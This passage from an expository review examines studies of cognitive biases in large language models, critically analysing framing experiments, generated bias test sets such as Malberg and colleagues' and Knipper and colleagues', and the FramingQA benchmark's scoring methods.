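Neither option was correct, so these choices had no accuracy score. In the two scenarios that gave an exact chance of success, both options kept 200 units on average. The other two gave a range of 10% to 50%, and the better average depended on where in that range the true chance lay. Chandramouli and Gernand measured only the gap, or how much more often a model chose the safe option when the scenario spoke of gains than when it spoke of losses. The gaps in percentage points, from the original and mirrored scenarios without paraphrases, were:

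| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4* |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2* | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, every model chose the safe option much less often under loss wording than under gain wording. The size of this gap also depended on how individual sentences were phrased. Across the original scenarios and their paraphrases, it varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

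The asterisks mark the two results with cards that met the researchers' standard for a small effect, which required the whole 95% confidence interval to lie within 10 points of zero. GPT-4.1's gap of 6 points with three cards did not qualify because its interval ran from 1.5 to 11.6. It was one of six inconclusive results among the 18 with cards, and more runs might have settled them. In the other ten, the gap was at least 10 points and the interval excluded zero.

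### Why the cards do not show a cure

The cards mostly counted against the gamble, so the table does not by itself show that more information makes most models less sensitive to wording. In the outbreak scenario, for example, the safe programme worked immediately and the risky one took about two weeks. The models usually opened the cards on reliability and the worst case, which emphasised the gamble's uncertainty and possible losses.

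Without cards, the models already chose the safe option 83% to 100% of the time under gain wording. Any general push towards safety therefore had more room to raise the figure for loss wording, and would narrow the gap even if the models remained just as sensitive to framing. For example, if loss wording always divides the odds of a safe choice by eight, the share of safe choices falls by 39 points when it would otherwise be 50%, but by only about 6 points when it would otherwise be 99%. Gemini's results fit this pattern. Its gap fell from 27 points with no cards to 7 with four, but the estimated effect of loss wording on the odds was about the same.

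The cards may also have worked because they often supplied the side of the safe option that the scenarios left out. DeKay found that describing both sides of both options more than halved the framing effect in people.

Adding cards also changed the format of the test. A model answered immediately when there were no cards, but first had to name the ones it wanted when there were. Comparing two cards with four avoids this problem, and in that comparison the gap shrank in four models and grew in Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini.

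### What the students add

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original scenarios and the cards to 198 Penn State students. When students had opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. When they had opened more cards, the two rates did not clearly differ.

The students chose how many cards to open, and those who opened more may have been more careful to begin with, so these figures do not show that reading more protects people from framing. The students also saw no mirrored scenarios, and the two gain-worded scenarios always came first. The 19-point difference could therefore reflect the topics or the students' fatigue as well as the wording. They opened all four cards in 54% of decisions in the first two scenarios but only 34% in the last two. The human data are compatible with an ordinary framing effect but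 too confounded to measure one or to show whether the models' gaps were larger.

### How the two studies fit together

Ge and colleagues report some models that framing hardly affects, while Chandramouli and Gernand found large gaps in every model they tested. The findings are compatible because Chandramouli and Gernand tested no reasoning models. They required their six models, from 2024 and 2025, to answer directly, and switched off Gemini's ability to think first. Both studies included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Ge and colleagues also placed in the conversational group.

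Chandramouli and Gernand say that their no-card results agree with the earlier study. Both studies do find that wording and format sway conversational models, but they measure different things. In Chandramouli and Gernand's test, a consistent model makes the same choice under both wordings, whereas Ge and colleagues gave full marks for switching. Ge and colleagues' benchmark would not apply to the two scenarios with an exact chance of success, because both options have the same average outcome and a chooser who cares only about averages would be indifferent. Neither study establishes how reasoning models respond to two descriptions of one outcome, which could be tested simply by running them on the mirrored scenarios.

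### The same problems in three languages

If a bias belongs to a model and not just to the English wording of a prompt, it should also appear in other languages. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash three tasks in English, Hebrew and Russian. The tasks tested availability bias and confirmation bias (the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes), but not framing.

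One task asked whether "yes" or "no" is the more common word. The correct answer, according to the researchers' text collections, is "no" in English and "yes" in Russian. GPT-4o was right in 2 of 58 runs in English and 49 of 53 in Russian. A model that favoured "yes" in both languages would produce the same pattern, so the gap is not necessarily an effect of language. Another task asked where in a word the letter R, or its equivalent, appears most often, so it too was about different facts in each language.

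Only a version of the Wason task had the same logic throughout. An airline agent has to check that passengers flying abroad show a passport, and must decide which of four passengers to check. The correct runs were:

| Model | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49 of 58 | 51 of 58 | 24 of 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54 of 58 | 55 of 58 | 53 of 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 of 58 | 58 of 58 | 53 of 53 |

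Two models did well in all three languages, but GPT-4o did much worse in Russian. Grander and colleagues see this as a sign that language shapes how a model reasons. However, they used only one prompt in each language, so a single awkward phrase in the Russian translation could also explain the result. Testing several independent translations would help separate the two explanations.

### How much a few problems can establish

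A few problems are enough to disprove a sweeping claim. For example, a 62-point gap between gain and loss wordings, with every topic presented in both, disproves the claim that GPT-4.1's choices never depend on such wording. The same experiment can show anyone planning to use a particular prompt that it is unsafe to rely on.

Four scenarios with the same structure are hardly a sufficient sample for estimating how strongly a model is biased in general. When GPT-4.1 could open cards, it chose the safe option in 269 of 270 runs on three of the loss-worded scenarios, but in only 66 of 90 on the fourth, an outbreak described by the number of deaths. That scenario closely resembles the disease problem, so the model may have been repeating a familiar pattern, or it may have reacted to the mention of death. GPT-4.1's average gap of 4 to 11 points combines three scenarios where wording made almost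 no difference with one where it made a large difference, so it doesn't accurately describe any of them.

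## Large sets of generated test pairs

To get beyond a handful of problems, computer scientists have begun to generate bias tests by writing templates with gaps and filling the gaps in many different ways. Two large studies did this, but only one kept the comparison between a control and a treatment.

### From 30 biases to 30,000 tests

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases in the kinds of decisions managers make. They began with a chart of 188 biases, counted how many publications mentioned each in connection with management, and kept the most discussed. They skipped a few that duplicated others or that they saw no way to test in a language model, such as the placebo effect.

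For each bias, they wrote a control template and a treatment template. Each describes a decision and lists the possible answers, but leaves blanks for details such as the manager's job and the task.

The details came from 200 scenarios. Malberg and colleagues took 25 industry groups from a standard classification and had GPT-4o list eight common management positions in each, then write a decision for each one. In one scenario, a clinical operations manager at a pharmaceutical company has to decide whether to go ahead with the last phase of a drug trial. The researchers read all 200 scenarios, found implausible ones in three industry groups, and replaced the scenarios for those groups.

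GPT-4o then filled the gaps to suit each scenario. When both templates had the same gap, the software copied the words from one to the other so that the two versions would not differ by accident. A separate program supplied values such as the anchors. With five tests for each combination of 30 biases and 200 scenarios, the full set had 30,000 tests.

Each model received the control and the treatment in separate calls, at temperature zero. It could reason freely before choosing, and another call to the same model extracted its choice from the reply. The options appeared in reverse order in a random half of the tests. The researchers spent $793.55 on model access for the whole project.

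The researchers read 300 of the tests, ten for each bias, and found three with flaws that could affect the result. That suggests an error rate of about 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 2.9%. Ten tests give little information about any single bias, however. If a fifth of the tests for one bias were faulty, a random sample of ten would include no faulty tests about 11% of the time. For seven biases, a program also checked whether GPT-4o had followed instructions such as leaving out numbers, and GPT-4o had followed them in at least 96.7% of cases.

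These checks show that the tests match their templates, but not that the templates measure the biases they are named after. Malberg and colleagues report in the 2025 version of their paper that they reviewed and revised the designs until they all agreed that each was valid. *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?* (2025) describes a stricter procedure for generated dilemmas in software engineering. The procedure used Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, to help check the reasoning in each test, and human reviewers judged 88% to 99% of the tests correct.

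### "More than 87%"

In one anchoring test, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who must allocate a budget for promoting a new service package on social media. In the control version, the model chooses an allocation from eleven options ranging from 0% to 100%. In the treatment version, it is first asked, "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" and then makes the same choice.

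The software picked 87 without regard to the marketing budget, so Malberg and colleagues treat it as irrelevant, but nothing in the prompt shows that the number is arbitrary. In an office, people rarely ask whether a colleague intends to spend more than 87% of a budget unless a figure of that size is under discussion. A manager who had planned to spend 40% could reasonably take the question as a hint that others expect much more. The two prompts therefore don't contain the same information, and some increase in the answer may be justified.

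The prompt also contains no sales figures, total budget or rival uses for the money, so no percentage is correct, and even a hint that is only weak evidence can reasonably change the answer a lot. Tversky and Kahneman avoided this problem by using a wheel of fortune, because their subjects could see that the number it landed on meant nothing.

Nineteen of the 20 models had a positive average score for anchoring. This is good evidence that the added question shifted their answers in the predicted direction, but much weaker evidence that the shift was an error.

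### Pairs that ask two different questions

Several other pairs differ in ways that should affect a sensible answer. The scores below are averages across all 20 models, on a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores are in the direction expected of people.

| Bias | Control | Treatment | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information bias (seeking information that cannot change the decision) | Asks how confident the model is about going ahead with a plan | Asks whether it needs more information to go ahead | 0.54 |
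| Survivorship bias (looking only at successes) | Gives the share of good and of bad candidates that have some characteristic | Gives only the share of good ones | 0.41 |
| Hindsight bias (thinking a known outcome was predictable) | Asks the model to assess an estimate made by independent evaluators | Asks the same, but reveals the true value | 0.33 |

Information bias has the highest average score of all 30 biases. The test treats high confidence in the first answer and a strong wish for information in the second as signs of bias. But someone can be fairly confident about a plan and still want to know more before acting on it, especially after reading only a short description. The bias is also supposed to consist of wanting useless information, and the test does not establish that the extra information would be useless.

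In the survivorship test, both shares lie between 90% and 95%. If 92% of good suppliers hold a certificate and 93% of bad ones do too, the certificate is nearly useless for telling them apart. But a model given only the first figure should give the certificate some weight, because bad suppliers might hold it much less often. Good reasoning would therefore produce a higher rating in the treatment, although the rating could still be too high.

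The hindsight pair has a milder version of the same problem, because the true value is evidence about what competent evaluators would have estimated. In the risk compensation test, the treatment is a statement that a new regulation has made the risky option safer. A model that then chooses this option more readily is responding to a lower risk.

The loss-aversion test contains an arithmetic mistake. The model chooses between a certain gain of *a* and a gamble with equal chances of winning λ*a* or losing *a*, where λ is greater than 2. Malberg and colleagues describe the gamble as more profitable on average, but its average payoff is (λ − 1)*a*/2, which exceeds *a* only if λ is greater than 3. If λ is 2.5, the average payoff is 0.75*a*, so a model that always took the certain gain would earn more on average and still count as loss-averse.

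Other designs are sounder. To test for status-quo bias, the researchers marked one of two options as the current arrangement in the control and the other in the treatment. A model that prefers one option regardless of the label will choose it both times, while a model with the bias will switch to whichever option is marked as current. A change of answer therefore indicates bias rather than an ordinary preference. On average, the models strongly favored the option not marked as current, the opposite of what people do.

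### A score that depends on where the answer starts

Call the control answer a₁ and the treatment answer a₂. For most tests, the score is

score = k(a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where max means the larger of the two answers, and k is either 1 or −1, so that a positive score always stands for the expected human direction. The full formula can also replace each answer with its distance from a reference value.

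Dividing by the larger answer keeps the score between −1 and 1, but it gives different scores to movements of the same size. The last column below shows the result of dividing by the length of the scale instead.

| Control answer | Treatment answer | Size of score | Movement as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
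| 80% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A manager who goes from 10% to 20% of a budget gets a score two and a half times as large as one who goes from 80% to 100%, although the second change is twice as large. Anyone who starts at zero gets the maximum score for any increase, however small.

The score also depends on whether the question asks about money spent or money kept. Spending 10% and then 20% is the same as keeping 90% and then 80%, but the first description gives a score of 0.50 and the second 0.11. Relative changes are reasonable for quantities such as prices, where going from $10 to $20 is a bigger step than going from $80 to $90, but they make less sense on a scale that could just as well be reversed.

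### Why random answers look more biased than the models

Malberg and colleagues also tested a program that picks options at random. Its average score was between −0.02 and 0.01 on each of the ten biases with the highest averages, because its positive and negative scores cancelled out, as the coin-tossing program's changes of answer did.

The researchers also reported an average absolute score, which ignores the signs. On this measure the random program scored 0.54, while the models averaged 0.36 and ranged from 0.32 to 0.41. The random program's answers therefore looked more biased than any model's.

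The figure of 0.54 follows from the formula. Two independent random picks from eleven percentages make 121 equally likely pairs. Pairs of identical answers score zero. For the other pairs, suppose the larger answer is m steps above zero. The smaller one can be 1 to m steps below it, which gives absolute scores of 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1. Each score occurs twice because either answer can come first, so the scores add up to m + 1. Adding m + 1 for every m from 1 to 10 gives 65, and 65/121 is about 0.54. Tests on the seven-point scale need a separate calculation.

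An average of absolute scores combines consistent bias with variation between tests. Suppose one model scores 0.5 on half of the tests and −0.5 on the rest. Its signed average is zero and its absolute average is 0.5. A second model that scores 0.3 on every test averages 0.3 on both measures. Only the second model leans consistently in one direction, but it looks less biased by absolute average.

Malberg and colleagues used absolute scores to compare models, and concluded that Google's Gemini models were among the least biased of the capable models. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.32 and GPT-4o scored 0.37. That gap could mean that GPT-4o was more biased, or only that its answers varied more from one prompt to another. Asking each control question twice, with a trivial change the second time, would have shown how much of each score came from this variation.

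The smallest model, a Llama with one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), shows another weakness of the ranking. It appeared remarkably unbiased, with signed averages of only 0.15 for anchoring and 0.10 for framing, and its absolute score of 0.32 tied for the lowest. But it failed to choose an option in 33% of the tests, and Malberg and colleagues suspected that its answers had little to do with good reasoning.

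Random guessing alone would not explain the model's results, since it would have pushed the absolute score up towards 0.54. The model may often have given the same answer to both versions regardless of their content. A table of bias scores should therefore also include each model's failure rate and, where the questions allow it, its accuracy.

### The same tests with a different formula

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, reused 30 of the tests, five for each of six biases, on seven models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Kraishan sent each version of a test ten times, averaged the answers for each version, and divided the difference between the averages by the length of the scale, which avoids the unequal counting described above.

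The results look very different from the earlier ones. Only anchoring ran in the human direction. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (sticking with a failing decision because one made it) leaned the opposite way in all seven models. With five tests per bias, however, only the framing reversal was statistically reliable. In the original study, framing averaged 0.41 in the human direction.

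Newer models may behave differently, but a sign difference between the printed formulas could also explain the result. Malberg and colleagues subtract the treatment answer from the control answer, and Kraishan does the reverse. Both then multiply by k, and Kraishan reports applying the benchmark's values of k as specified. If Kraishan used those values unchanged in the new formula, a human-like framing effect would come out negative.

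Suppose a model rates a product 6 out of 7 under the favourable description, which is the control, and 4 under the unfavourable one. With k = 1, the original numerator is 6 − 4 = 2 and the new one is 4 − 6 = −2. The sign could stay the same for anchoring if the original test measures distance from the anchor. If the anchor is 87 and the answer rises from 40 to 60, the distance shrinks by 20 and the answer increases by 20, so both calculations give a positive number.

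Kraishan says positive scores are always meant to indicate a bias in the human direction, so the software may handle the signs correctly even though the formulas do not show how. Checking the raw answers would show whether it does. Until someone checks them, the reversal is poor evidence that newer models have biases opposite to those of people.

Kraishan also assumes that both versions of each test contain the same information relevant to the decision. This is doubtful for the anchoring question. It is also doubtful for the availability tests, where the treatment version adds a recent example of the event whose probability the model has to estimate. A recent example is often evidence, though weak, that the event is fairly common.

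### 2.8 million answers without a control

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight biases. Computer scientists and psychologists at the University of Central Florida wrote the 220 templates by hand, 20 to 40 for each bias, whereas Malberg and colleagues had used one pair for each.

Software filled the gaps in each template in 25 ways, which made 5,500 scenarios. The team then wrote each scenario at five levels of detail, from a bare question to one with background facts and instructions to be objective, which made 27,500 prompts. They ran 20 of the models at several temperatures and the other 25 at only one. That made 105 combinations of model and temperature, which gives 2,887,500 answers.

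The models could reply in their own words. A program searched each reply for text resembling one of the answer options and used nearby positive and negative words to determine whether the model endorsed or rejected that option. The team then classified the answer as biased, unbiased or unrelated, whether or not it was correct. A model's "bias resistance" is the share of its answers that the team did not classify as biased. The average share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model. Bridge-AI Lab's *Ranking LLMs on Cognitive Biases* uses the resistance scores for a public league table.

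These percentages don't measure how much the suspected trigger changes a model's answers, because every prompt contains the trigger and there is no version without it for comparison. In one of the team's illustrative examples, a model is told that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstates last year, then asked how many people live in Florida. An answer in the hundreds of thousands counts as anchoring, because the true figure is over 20 million. But a model that knows nothing about Florida might give that answer without seeing the first number.

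The percentages also need a comparison with chance, which Knipper and colleagues do not report. What a random chooser would score depends on the options:

| Sample question | Options | Answers that count as biased | Biased share for a random chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two surgeons would you choose? | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Is it good, bad or neither that people in a room are laughing? | 3 | 2 | 67% |
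| Who is more likely to be a photographer: Benjamin, James or either? | 3 | 1, if only the stereotyped answer counts | 33% |

Random choice could produce the worst model's 57.3%, so that score alone is not evidence of a human-like bias. o4-mini's 17.8% is better than chance for any of these formats. Some scores for single biases are harder to explain by guessing. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the biased answer to 86.8% of the framing questions, well above the 50% expected from guessing if they all had two options.

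Another problem is that the formula, taken literally, counts unrelated answers towards resistance because they are not biased. A program that gave only unrelated answers would score 100%.

### Three sample questions

Knipper and colleagues illustrate each bias with a short example. Three of them show how much depends on the label given to an answer.

In the framing example, one surgeon has an 11% mortality rate and another, equally qualified, has an 83% success rate. If success means survival, the first surgeon's success rate is 89%, so choosing the second is a mistake, and a tester can mark it using an answer key. The mistake could come from the attractive word "success" or from failing to subtract 11 from 100. To find out which, the tester could describe the first surgeon by an 89% success rate and the second by a 17% mortality rate. A model that reacts to the wording would then choose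 the second surgeon less often, while one that is merely bad at subtraction might not.

Success may also mean more than survival. If 83% of the second surgeon's patients recover, 12% survive without improving and 5% die, that surgeon has a lower death rate than the first. A model's choice based on this reading would be reasonable.

The second example offers a choice between a certain 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, and Knipper and colleagues count choosing the certain 100 as biased. But preferring the sure gain is risk aversion, which expected utility theory permits.

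The bias is supposed to be a special dislike of losses, which a pair of prompts could test for directly. In the second version, the player first hands over 50 coins, then chooses between a certain 150 and an 80% chance of 250. As in the first version, the player ends up 100 ahead with the certain option, and either 200 ahead or 50 behind with the gamble. A player who is cautious only about the final amount should therefore choose the same way in both versions, and one who takes the certain amount only when the gamble mentions a loss is reacting to the description.

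In the third example, one of two people is an electrician and the other a therapist. One wears overalls and boots, and the other wears dress trousers and a shirt. Knipper and colleagues count it as biased to say that the person in dress trousers is the therapist, because they hold that either is equally likely to be. But if electricians and therapists dress differently, the two are no longer equally likely once one has seen the clothes.

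Suppose that 40% of electricians wear overalls on a given day and 20% wear dress clothes, while 5% of therapists wear overalls and 50% wear dress clothes. These numbers are invented. If the person in overalls is the electrician, the probability of seeing these two outfits is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. If that person is the therapist, it is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. Since the two possibilities were equally likely at first, Bayes' rule gives

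P(the person in dress clothes is the therapist) = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 95%

The conclusion also holds for a weaker stereotype. If each outfit were only 1.5 times as common in the expected profession, the odds would be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 69%. The answer that counts as biased is correct as long as clothes carry some information about jobs. A model could still be biased by being too sure, but a question with no probabilities in the answers cannot detect that.

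A question from the actual tests has the same defect. It asked Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, whether a casually dressed man with tattoos, a formally dressed man or "either" was more likely to be a photographer. The model chose the tattooed man, while noting that clothing has no definitive link to profession. The team classified this answer as biased and "It could be either" as unbiased. But the prompt asked which man was more likely to be a photographer, and "It could be either" only means that both are possible.

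### What happens in larger models

The abstract and conclusion give different versions of the main result about model size. According to the abstract, models with more than 32 billion parameters "can reduce bias in 39.5% of cases", which is a measure of how often larger models do better. The conclusion instead gives 39.5% as the largest reduction in bias, which can't be inferred from the abstract's figure because modest improvements in 39.5% of cases are compatible with almost any maximum.

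The data also give little reason to single out models above 32 billion parameters. Knipper and colleagues found the largest reductions in bias below that size. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of biased answers fell from 57.3% at half a billion parameters to 30.6% at 32 billion, and did not change at 72 billion.

Part of this fall may be unrelated to resisting biases. If the smallest models often guess and larger ones understand the question, the share of biased answers will drop from the level of chance even if no model reacts to the trigger. Malberg and colleagues, who used controls, found no clear general relationship between size and bias, though their absolute scores also have problems.

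The comparison between levels of detail is more reliable, because the same models answered the same scenarios in each form. For availability bias, average resistance rose from 72.2% with the least detailed prompts to 87.1% at the fourth level of detail. For overattribution, the tendency to explain behaviour by character and overlook circumstances, average resistance fell from 66.7% to 52.3% at the third level. The prompts caused these shifts, but the more detailed prompts changed several things at once, including the background information and the request to be rational, so the comparison does not show which change was responsible.

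### What more tests can add

Large sets have two advantages over a few famous problems. Averages from 1,000 tests are precise enough to reveal small shifts, as the random program's near-zero scores show. New scenarios are also less likely than the disease problem to appear in a model's training data, at least until the set is public. Malberg and colleagues published their set and asked that nobody train models on it, but they can't enforce this.

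The precision is easy to overstate, though, because tests from the same template share its peculiarities. Suppose a tester wants a model's average anchoring score over all reasonable ways of testing for anchoring. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true averages for different templates, and σ the standard deviation of scores within a template. With T templates and N tests in total, spread evenly, the standard error of the overall average is

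√(τ²/T + σ²/N)

With invented values of τ = 0.2 and σ = 0.6, a thousand tests from one template give a standard error of 0.201. A million tests from that template give 0.200, because only the second term shrinks. A thousand tests spread across 20 templates give 0.049. Writing 19 more templates therefore reduces the error far more than generating another 999,000 tests from the first. By this standard, Knipper and colleagues' 20 to 40 templates for each bias are a real improvement on the single pair that Malberg and colleagues used.

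The formula assumes that the faults of different templates are independent and average out. They won't if every template has the same fault, such as an anchor that sounds like advice or a missing control. Testers then have to change the design, for instance by adding the missing version or, like *CogBias* (2026), by using only tasks whose correct answers they can compute. Because each of Knipper and colleagues' templates was reused to produce 25 × 5 × 105 = 13,125 answers, one mistaken rule for labelling the photographer question could misclassify thousands of them.

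## Tests that score accuracy and consistency on the same questions

A tester can measure both accuracy and consistency from the same replies by asking several versions of questions that each have one correct answer. FramingQA, a benchmark from September 2026, does this on a large scale. In Malberg and colleagues' anchoring test, by contrast, the marketing manager could allocate any share of the budget without being wrong, so the replies can't be scored for accuracy.

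### One legal case in many wordings

In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) collected 756 cases: 294 from law, 200 from personal finance, 100 from medicine, and 162 household tasks for a simulated robot. Specialists in each field set the correct answer and some plausible wrong ones. A language model then drafted differently worded questions about each case, and the specialists accepted or rejected them. This produced 54,756 questions, including 37,294 yes/no and 16,328 multiple-choice.

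In one legal case, someone wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local branch has closed for good, and asks which office to file against. The key classes this as a "courts" question, which concerns legal procedure. Some of the versions are shown here, with the cited evidence shortened:

| Question about the case | Answer in the key |
|---|---|
| Is this a courts question? | Yes |
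| This is not a courts question, correct? | No |
| Is this a consumer question? | No |
| This is not a consumer question, correct? | Yes |
| Is this a courts question, based on the request for help with filing? | Yes |
| Is this a courts question, based on the complaint about the closed branch? | No |
| Given the complaint about the closed branch, is this a consumer question? | No |

With all the phrasings, wrong categories and pieces of evidence, a case has about 63 yes/no versions on average and about 33 multiple-choice ones.

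Mean accuracy is the share of all these questions that a model answers correctly. Strict accuracy is the share of cases in which it answers every version correctly. A model that said yes to the first four questions in the table would get two right, so its mean accuracy on them would be 50%, but the case would add nothing to its strict accuracy.

Kim and colleagues tested nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Phi families:

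| | Mean accuracy | Strict accuracy over all versions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 52.4% to 61.0% | 0.0% for every model |
| Multiple-choice questions | 48.0% to 60.3% | 1.4% to 35.2% |

They conclude that the two scores differ because whether these models answer correctly depends on the form of the question, not because the models lack knowledge. The yes/no results are weak evidence for that conclusion because several other things could have produced them.

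### Why the yes/no score reveals little about framing

The templates give each case as many questions with the correct answer "yes" as with "no", so a program that always said yes would have a mean accuracy of 50% and a strict accuracy of zero. The models' mean accuracy was only slightly higher than 50%, and some models leaned towards yes. Mistral 7B answered all the "yes" questions correctly in 30.8% of cases, but it never answered all the "no" questions in a case correctly.

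Strict accuracy also falls as a tester adds versions. If a model answers each version correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all n versions right with probability

pⁿ

A model that is 90% accurate on single questions would get all 20 versions right about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12) and all 63 versions right about 0.13% of the time. It would need to be 98.9% accurate on single questions to get all 63 right half the time. Strict scores are therefore not comparable between tests with different numbers of versions, or between FramingQA's yes/no and multiple-choice formats.

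Neutral rewording lowers strict accuracy too. Faghih and colleagues wrote paraphrases that favoured no answer, and had people check samples for changes in meaning. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording. But it got 15% of the problems right in some wordings and wrong in others, so its strict accuracy was at most 85%. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that read pathology slides. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on their accuracy, but changed their answers to between 8% and 23% of the questions. To attribute a low strict score to framing, a tester would have to show that loaded wordings lower it more than the same number of neutral ones.

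Answers to the negated questions are also ambiguous, because English speakers use "yes" and "no" in two ways. Asked "This is not a courts question, correct?", someone who thinks it is one might say "no", meaning "no, that's incorrect", or "yes", meaning "yes, it is". The answer key counts only the first as correct. Half of FramingQA's yes/no questions are negated, so a model that knew the right category for every case but answered all the negated questions in the second way would have a mean accuracy of 50% and a strict accuracy of zero. This is close to what Kim and colleagues found.

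One of their templates is worse because it produces questions like "Is this not a courts question?", which usually suggests that it is one. People who agree say "yes", but the answer key has "no". Each case has four questions of this form, one for the right category and three for wrong ones, so a model that read them in the ordinary way would have a strict accuracy of zero even if it answered everything else correctly.

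Models may also overlook the word "not". *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) tested 23 models on ethical decisions and found that negation caused most of the failures. Some models endorsed an action 80% to 97% of the time even when asked whether it should not be taken. Misreading a sentence in this way is a serious defect, but it is not a framing effect.

Some versions of a question cite different evidence. The case in the table is a courts question, but the answer key gives "no" when the question adds "based on the complaint about the closed branch", because that complaint is not what makes it a courts question. A model that answers "yes" may have identified the category correctly and taken the added phrase as background. About 14% of the yes/no questions cite evidence for a wrong answer in this way. Kim and colleagues argue that a model that gets one version right should get them all right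 because the facts of the case never change, but these versions change the question.

The categories also overlap. FramingQA's description of consumer questions includes small claims about the quality of a service, so a customer's small claim against a chain could reasonably count as both a consumer question and a courts question.

Finally, the models could not reason before they answered. Kim and colleagues limited replies to eight tokens for yes/no questions and 16 for multiple-choice ones to measure direct answers. They left reasoning models and closed models for later work. When Faghih and colleagues switched on extended reasoning in six Qwen3 models, accuracy and consistency both improved, although many answers still changed with the wording. FramingQA's scores therefore probably understate how consistent the same models would be if they could reason first, and they are a poor guide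 to the leading models of late 2026.

### What the multiple-choice questions show

The multiple-choice questions avoid several of these problems. None of them is negated, a random guess among four options is right only 25% of the time, and each case has a neutral version that can serve as a control. The models answered 55% to 62% of the neutral questions correctly. Their accuracy changed when the question named one of the options, as in "Is this a consumer question?", without citing any evidence:

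| Model | Accuracy when the question names the right option | Accuracy when it names a wrong option | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87.9% | 27.5% | 60 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5% | 29.3% | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 34.3% | 50 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.5% | 41.3% | 43 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 79.7% | 44.0% | 36 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 47.7% | 34 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 54.5% | 19 |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.3% | 55.0% | 15 |
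| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 61.0% | 6 |

This is much better evidence of bias than the strict scores, because every model moved towards the option named in the question. Within each family, the larger models moved less. A test with only questions that named the right option would have put Mistral 7B ahead of Llama 3.1 70B by 20 points, simply because Mistral agreed with the question more often.

Sher and McKenzie would point out that these wordings are not information equivalent. People who ask whether something is a consumer question often have a reason to think that it is, so an unsure model may be justified in giving the hint some weight. But the case description contains the facts needed to answer, and small models gave the hints too much weight, since following wrong ones made them miss many questions they would otherwise have got right.

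Strict accuracy can't reveal this kind of pattern, because it marks a case wrong whichever way the answer moves. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) measured the direction of errors in another setting, by asking models to compare quantities in logically equivalent wordings. It found that their errors tended systematically in the direction of the framing.

Kim and colleagues' published averages understate the effect of wrong hints. They report 48% to 62% accuracy on questions biased towards a wrong answer, but this figure includes questions that cite evidence for a wrong option. Models answered those questions correctly 67% to 85% of the time, more often than neutral questions, probably because the printed templates still name the right option, as in "Is this a courts question, based on the complaint about the closed branch?" The researchers infer that cited evidence has almost no effect once the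 question also names an answer, but their comparison may confuse the effect of the evidence with the effect of the named answer.

### What the comparison with independent errors answers

Kim and colleagues checked whether low strict scores merely reflect the number of chances to fail. They multiplied a model's accuracies on the individual versions, which gives the strict accuracy to expect if its errors were independent. For Llama 3.1 70B on the multiple-choice questions, the expected strict accuracy was about 0.00005%, and the observed figure was 40%. Their main results give 31.1%, so the comparison seems to cover a slightly different set of questions. The other models' scores were also far higher than they would be if errors were independent.

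The multiple-choice scores are therefore not just pⁿ. Errors cluster, with the model getting some cases right in every version and repeatedly failing others. But clustering would also be expected if the model knew the answers to some cases and not others, which counts against the claim that a lack of knowledge was not the problem.

A simple calculation shows how much of the gap between mean and strict accuracy could come from guessing rather than wording. Suppose a model knows 45% of the answers, gives them regardless of wording, and picks at random among the four options for the rest. Its mean accuracy is 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.25, or about 59%, and its strict accuracy is about 45%. Llama 3.1 70B had a mean accuracy of 58.8% and a strict accuracy of 31.1%, so ignorance alone could account for about half of the gap. For Gemma 3 4B, with a mean accuracy of 48.4%, the same calculation gives a strict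 accuracy of 31%, but the actual figure was 1.4%. Wording probably lowered its strict accuracy a lot, which fits the 60-point gap in the table above.

The comparison does not help with the yes/no questions. No model got every version of even one case right, and the models' tendency to answer yes, the negated wording and the disputed answers would also cause errors to cluster.

### Instructions for a robot

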